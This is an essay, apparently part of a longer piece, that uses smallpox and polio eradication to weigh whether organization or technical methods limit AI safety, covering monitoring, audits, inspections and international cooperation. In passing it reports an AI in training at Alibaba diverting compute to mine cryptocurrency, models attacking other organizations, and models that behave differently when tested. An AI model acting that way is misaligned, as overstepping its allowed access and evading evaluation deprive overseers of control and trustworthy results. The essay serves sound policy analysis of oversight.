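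Anthropic's delay shows that a company can stop without having promised to, but outsiders can't count on it to do so again. Amodei argues that voluntary measures are not enough and that safety rules should be law. He has said Anthropic will extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January, and for now Anthropic decides what is good enough.

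## How far the lesson of the two campaigns applies to AI safety

Even where AI safety methods work, the fourth premise holds only if AI safety resembles smallpox and polio in other important respects. Most people who draw the comparison cite smallpox to make a narrower point, that rivals can cooperate or that a few determined people can achieve a great deal, and say little about whether AI safety methods work.

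### Who draws the comparison

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, gave William Foege and Viktor Zhdanov a joint award of $100,000 in December 2020. According to Axios' *The doctors who saved millions of lives by helping eradicate smallpox* (2020), the institute focuses on threats to humanity's survival and gives the award each year to people who helped avert a catastrophe. *Future Of Life Award 2020* (2020), the institute's announcement, does not mention AI. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, comes closest to doing so when he calls biology "a role model for other sciences struggling to help and not harm" because it eradicated smallpox and banned biological weapons. The ban is a poor example, since the Soviet Union signed it while secretly developing smallpox as a weapon.

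EA Forum's *Viktor Zhdanov* reports that two effective altruists, Gordon Irlam and William MacAskill, have argued that Zhdanov did more good than anyone else in history. Whether he did depends on what would have happened without him. WHO's first director-general had proposed a smallpox campaign in 1953, so someone else might have persuaded the World Health Assembly a few years after Zhdanov did.

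In May 2026 another writer in the movement applied the history to AI safety. The smallpox program survived a 1966 vote by a margin of two, when many leaders of international health thought eradication was unrealistic. The writer concluded that people who worry about AI should not assume that someone better qualified is already making the important decisions. This gives individuals a reason to try, whether or not a working method exists.

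Others cite the cooperation between governments. Tristan Harris, who campaigns for limits on AI, said in a podcast that The Singju Post transcribed that the Soviet Union and the United States had collaborated on smallpox vaccines during the Cold War, so the United States and China could cooperate on dangerous AI. This overstates how closely the Soviets and Americans worked together, because they made most of their contributions separately.

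*From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026) discusses the four global AI summits held since 2023. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and attended all four, says smallpox eradication also took many meetings that seemed to accomplish nothing. Carroll reports that Foege drew a similar conclusion, that eradication proves "global efforts are possible". None of them claims that AI safety already has an equivalent of the smallpox vaccine, and Cuéllar thinks the work of aligning AI with what is good for people has barely begun.

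### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak claim is that having a working method does not ensure that people use it. The smallpox vaccine alone proves this, and few people who work on AI safety would disagree. Even technical researchers often discuss competition between companies. The incidents of 2026, in which developers had monitors but did not run them on risky tests, show that the claim holds for AI too.

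The strong claim is that organization is now the main limit on AI safety, so using existing methods more widely would help more than researching new ones. Whether this is true depends on how hard the technical problem is, and experts disagree widely about that. *How hard a problem is alignment* discusses a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic that sets out five levels of difficulty. At one level, alignment is about as hard as the Apollo moon program, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money. A problem that hard would justify a huge increase in research. Another level is "impossible", and the essay argues that if there were strong evidence for it, the only rational course would be to pause AI development.

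The organizers of the smallpox campaign in 1967 faced a narrower range of possibilities than people working on AI safety do, because dozens of countries had already eliminated the disease by vaccination. No AI developer has a comparable record of keeping highly capable models within their limits.

Developers respond to this uncertainty by combining methods. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) note that every alignment technique fails under some conditions, and ask whether different techniques fail under the same ones. If they do, adding another technique helps little, just as another polio vaccination round helps little if it misses the same families as the last one.

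The strong claim is also more ambiguous for AI than for smallpox, because a company can decide not to build or release an AI system, while nobody could decide to stop making smallpox. If "better organization" includes an enforced pause, almost any danger from AI has an organizational solution, even if no safety method works. The strong claim would then be true almost by definition, and would not help anyone choose between research and wider use of existing methods. The claim is more useful when applied to one method at a time. On the evidence from 2026, organization was the main limit on isolating tests and monitoring them live, but not on training the most capable models to respect limits by themselves.

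### AI changes faster than smallpox did

The smallpox virus changed so little that vaccination with a related virus worked against it from 1796 to the last case. But developers replace their AI models every few months, and a safety method that works on one model may work less well on the next. This has already happened with monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A regulator could spend two years getting every company to adopt such a monitor, only to find that it no longer detected much.

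But organization can sometimes keep up with a changing target. Influenza viruses change constantly, so WHO recommends vaccine strains twice a year and manufacturers update their products. AI companies could similarly rerun their safety tests on each new model. The comparison is limited because vaccine makers know how to update a flu vaccine, while AI developers do not always know what new behavior to test for. Precautions such as cutting off internet access depend less on the particular model, although a more capable one may find a security flaw that its predecessor missed.

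Even the smallpox vaccine could have become much harder to use. It contained a live virus that could kill people with weak immune systems, and doctors reported the first cases of AIDS in 1981, less than four years after the last natural case of smallpox. If the 1966 vote had failed and the campaign had started a decade later, vaccinators in Africa might have been giving this vaccine to large numbers of people who did not know they had HIV. A delay in organizing the campaign could therefore have created a technical limit. AI safety methods that work now could also stop working during a delay, which is a good reason to use them before that happens.

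### Who gains from safety, and who profits from the danger

A vaccine protects the person who accepts it, but much of the benefit of an AI safety method goes to people outside the company that pays for it. Suppose a monitoring system costs a developer $10 million a year and prevents an average of $100 million a year in damage, of which only $5 million would fall on the developer. Using the system would leave society $90 million a year better off and the developer $5 million a year worse off. The developer would have a financial reason to use it only if a law or a court made the developer bear more than $10 million of the annual damage.

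Vaccination campaigns faced a similar problem near the end. When a disease becomes rare, a family gains little from another dose, and some villages in Pakistan now refuse polio drops to bargain for roads or electricity. Developers may also bear more of the damage than in the example, since OpenAI had to interrupt its training after its models attacked other organizations. Governments have a selfish reason for caution too. Some advocates of cooperation argue that neither American nor Chinese leaders want a company in their own country to build an AI that nobody can control, and that both would act to prevent it without a treaty. But leaders will do so only if they believe the danger is real.

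The objection about profits is harder to answer. Nobody made money from smallpox, although some people came to treat the polio campaign as a source of income. AI developers earn their revenue from the systems that create the risk. Harris cites an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that the world spends 2,000 times as much on making AI more powerful as on making it safe. Harris does not explain how Russell calculated this, and much AI work could count as either, but the gap is probably large.

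Cuéllar thinks companies accepted voluntary testing partly because people adopt a technology faster when they trust it. Buyers of electric cars, for example, want batteries that do not explode. This argument is good where customers can see the harm, but it is less convincing for internal tests, because a customer who is happy with a chatbot cannot know whether its developer disconnected a test computer from the internet.

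One of Cuéllar's other examples, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, is closer to AI in this respect than smallpox is. Chemical companies profited from the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and governments still agreed to restrict those gases. But the companies could sell substitutes, while a company that delays its most capable AI model may have nothing else to sell that customers want as much.

### Finding failures that nobody can see

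Harris's interviewer, Chris Williamson, objected that smallpox gives warning through small outbreaks, while AI might keep making life better until something suddenly goes badly wrong. Harris agreed and recalled Tegmark's remark that the view keeps improving up to the edge of the cliff.

The incidents of 2026 are a partial reply, because they gave warning before any catastrophe. But Anthropic missed its own incidents for months, which makes them more like polio, which can spread unnoticed, than smallpox, which causes a visible rash. Testing before release can also miss problems. If a model completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 runs, since 0.999^3000 is about 5%. If that model then performs a million tasks a day, it could still fail about 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the model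 behaves the same way in use as in tests, but some models can tell the difference and, unlike poliovirus, may change their behavior when tested.

*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* states that "detection is more important than prevention." Surveillance and containment applied much the same principle to smallpox, and worked because the disease spread slowly enough for teams to act. Computer attacks can spread in minutes, so detection would need to be paired with an automatic way to stop them.

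Sewage testing may be a better model for AI, because it can find poliovirus even when nobody has symptoms. Harris describes how a firewall at the Chinese company Alibaba flagged a burst of security violations from its training servers. An AI in training had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to. The firewall recorded network traffic and did not rely on what the model wrote about its intentions. Such a system can miss harm that involves no unusual traffic, just as sewage tests miss villages without sewers.

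### Whether there is a second chance

WHO's first smallpox program failed, and a better one replaced it eight years later. The polio campaign has missed every deadline since 2000 and is still running. Children died or became paralyzed during these delays, but people could still try again. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, or killed enough people, nobody could start a second campaign.

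Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argues that developers will not have to get everything right at once. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as saying, "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." Companies release successive versions, so they can learn from the failures of each. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger of uncontrolled AI, still fears there will not be enough time for this.

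Leike's reply is strong as long as failures are survivable and each model resembles the last. Engineers improved steam engines by studying the ones that broke, and Anthropic learned a good deal from its four incidents. The reply is weaker if a new model is so capable that nobody could recover from its first serious failure. Nobody knows whether or when such a model will be built. The possibility makes it more urgent to use existing methods. It also makes research more valuable, because developers would need good evidence that a method works before relying on it.

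### Measuring results

Some management lessons may apply to AI even if the strong claim is wrong. One lesson Cohen draws from smallpox is to set targets for results instead of only counting activity, such as doses given. For AI, the equivalent of counting doses is counting the tests a company has run or the safety documents it has published. Better measures would be how often a model goes beyond what it is permitted to do in real work, how long staff take to notice, and whether the same failure happens again.

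Companies' voluntary promises mostly concern activity. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers agreed to test their most capable models. Cuéllar considers this a good start but complains that such promises are too general, because they don't specify which tests a company will run, how much outsiders will be involved, or who will hear about serious incidents. He notes that New York and California have since passed laws requiring some transparency about testing. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

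Regulators would have to use incident counts carefully. An AI company that starts searching its records will find more incidents, just as India's searchers found more smallpox, and a regulator that punishes it for the higher number will discourage other companies from searching.

### Making the method easy to use

The bifurcated needle meant that the smallpox campaign no longer needed highly skilled vaccinators. An AI safety method would be similarly easy to use if it were on by default. For example, a test environment could block internet access unless two people deliberately enabled it, so engineers in a hurry would have this protection without taking any extra steps.

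The nearest counterpart that Singh and Cuéllar discuss is ROOST, a project announced at the Paris summit in 2025 to build free, open-source safety tools. It should help smaller companies that cannot afford to develop their own. But free tools would not solve the problem at a large developer that already has a good monitor but leaves some of its tests out.

### Independent inspection

Veterans of the smallpox campaign recall in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that they constantly used a management slogan beginning "You get what you inspect". India's program could not rely on supervisors' reports, so it sent independent assessors to the places workers were most likely to have skipped.

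In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). This could improve on audits that rely on what a company chooses to show, but the evaluators would need to pick for themselves which tests and records to examine, as the smallpox assessors did.

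The White House accord of September 29 covers more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. One advantage of an audit law, such as Illinois's SB 315, is that a company cannot withdraw from it when a competitor gets ahead. But legally required audits can still be weak if companies choose and pay their own auditors, or if the auditors only check that the paperwork exists.

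Inspection between rival countries is harder, but it has been done. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped the two governments make progress on arms control. A dangerous training run may be harder to detect than an underground explosion, which shakes the ground, because the run may look from outside like any other use of a data center.

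### The least careful developer

Eradication depends on the country that does the least, and AI safety may depend in a similar way on the least careful developer. Suppose, for illustration, that nine companies each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a tenth company has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999^9 × 0.9, or about 10.8%. Halving the risk at all nine careful companies reduces this only to 10.4%, while halving the risk at the tenth company reduces it to 5.9%. Better safety at Anthropic or OpenAI may therefore do little for the world if another developer with equally capable models neglects safety.

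The smallpox campaign could usually help the country furthest behind, because that country lacked money or staff and wanted the disease gone. A careless AI developer may have plenty of money and think that caution would make it lose its lead. Paying it to slow down would be expensive, and its rivals would have to trust it to keep the agreement.

Cooperation between the United States and China on AI is at an early stage. After a summit in Beijing in spring 2026, President Donald Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", China-US Focus reported. In September the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China calls the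 talks simply an AI dialogue. The different names suggest the two sides may not yet agree on what problem they are discussing.

The smallpox campaign also depended on countries other than the superpowers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) warns that leaving AI to a "club" of technologically advanced states could deepen global inequality, a criticism also made of the rules on nuclear weapons. Countries outside the club would have little reason to follow its rules.

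### Protecting trust

The CIA's fake vaccination drive in Pakistan made people suspicious of health workers who had nothing to do with it. AI safety inspectors could lose trust in the same way, because they need access to a company's most valuable secrets and in some cases to military ones. If an intelligence agency used even one inspection to steal a rival's methods, other developers and governments would have good reason to refuse inspections. An agreement on inspections should therefore explicitly forbid using them for spying. Outsiders would struggle to check that governments were obeying, as they do with the White House's promise that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programs in its operations.

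Sharing safety methods can also reveal secrets. The same review describes a study by Ding (2024) of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and great trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Smallpox vaccine was much easier to share, since a Soviet factory could send a million doses abroad without revealing anything about the country's weapons. Some AI safety methods, such as a rule for handling alerts, can also be shared without revealing secrets. Others may require detailed knowledge of how a model works, which a company might reasonably refuse to give to a competitor.

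Henderson kept the trust of Soviet officials partly by complaining about bad vaccine in private. AI inspectors may also have to choose between reporting problems privately and making them public. Confidential reports encourage companies to be frank, but they leave customers and other possible victims uninformed. An inspector could keep a company's technical details secret but publish that an incident had occurred and what harm it had done.

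### What two chosen cases can support

Smallpox and polio are a biased sample of problems with a known technical solution. People choose smallpox because it was eradicated, and polio because its last cases have persisted for so long. They rarely write about useful inventions that spread quickly with little effort, or about methods that failed for purely technical reasons, which don't make a good story about organization.

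Only one of the seven attempts to eradicate a human disease has succeeded so far. If those seven were a random sample of similar campaigns, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from under 1% to about 58%. They were not a random sample, so even that range is too precise. Smallpox was also an unusually suitable target. *Smallpox eradication* reports that an international task force has since assessed more than 90 infectious diseases and found only seven other candidates for eradication.

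A different choice of diseases would suggest different lessons. Someone who had studied only the malaria campaign, which failed despite its money and staff, would conclude that technology was the limit. Guinea worm, a parasite caught from drinking water, suggests almost the opposite. It has no vaccine or medicine, yet a campaign that relied on clean water and changes in behavior reduced it to 13 human cases in 2022 and 10 in 2025. That campaign has not finished either, because the worm turned out to infect animals too.

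Smallpox disproves the idea that a good tool always spreads by itself, and the idea that hostile powers never cooperate on a shared danger. But two campaigns cannot show how often organization is the missing part, or whether it is missing in AI. Cohen calls it "inherently challenging" to draw lessons from smallpox even for malaria, another infectious disease that many of the same institutions fight, because malaria spreads differently and the tools against it are weaker. Both reasons apply more strongly to AI.
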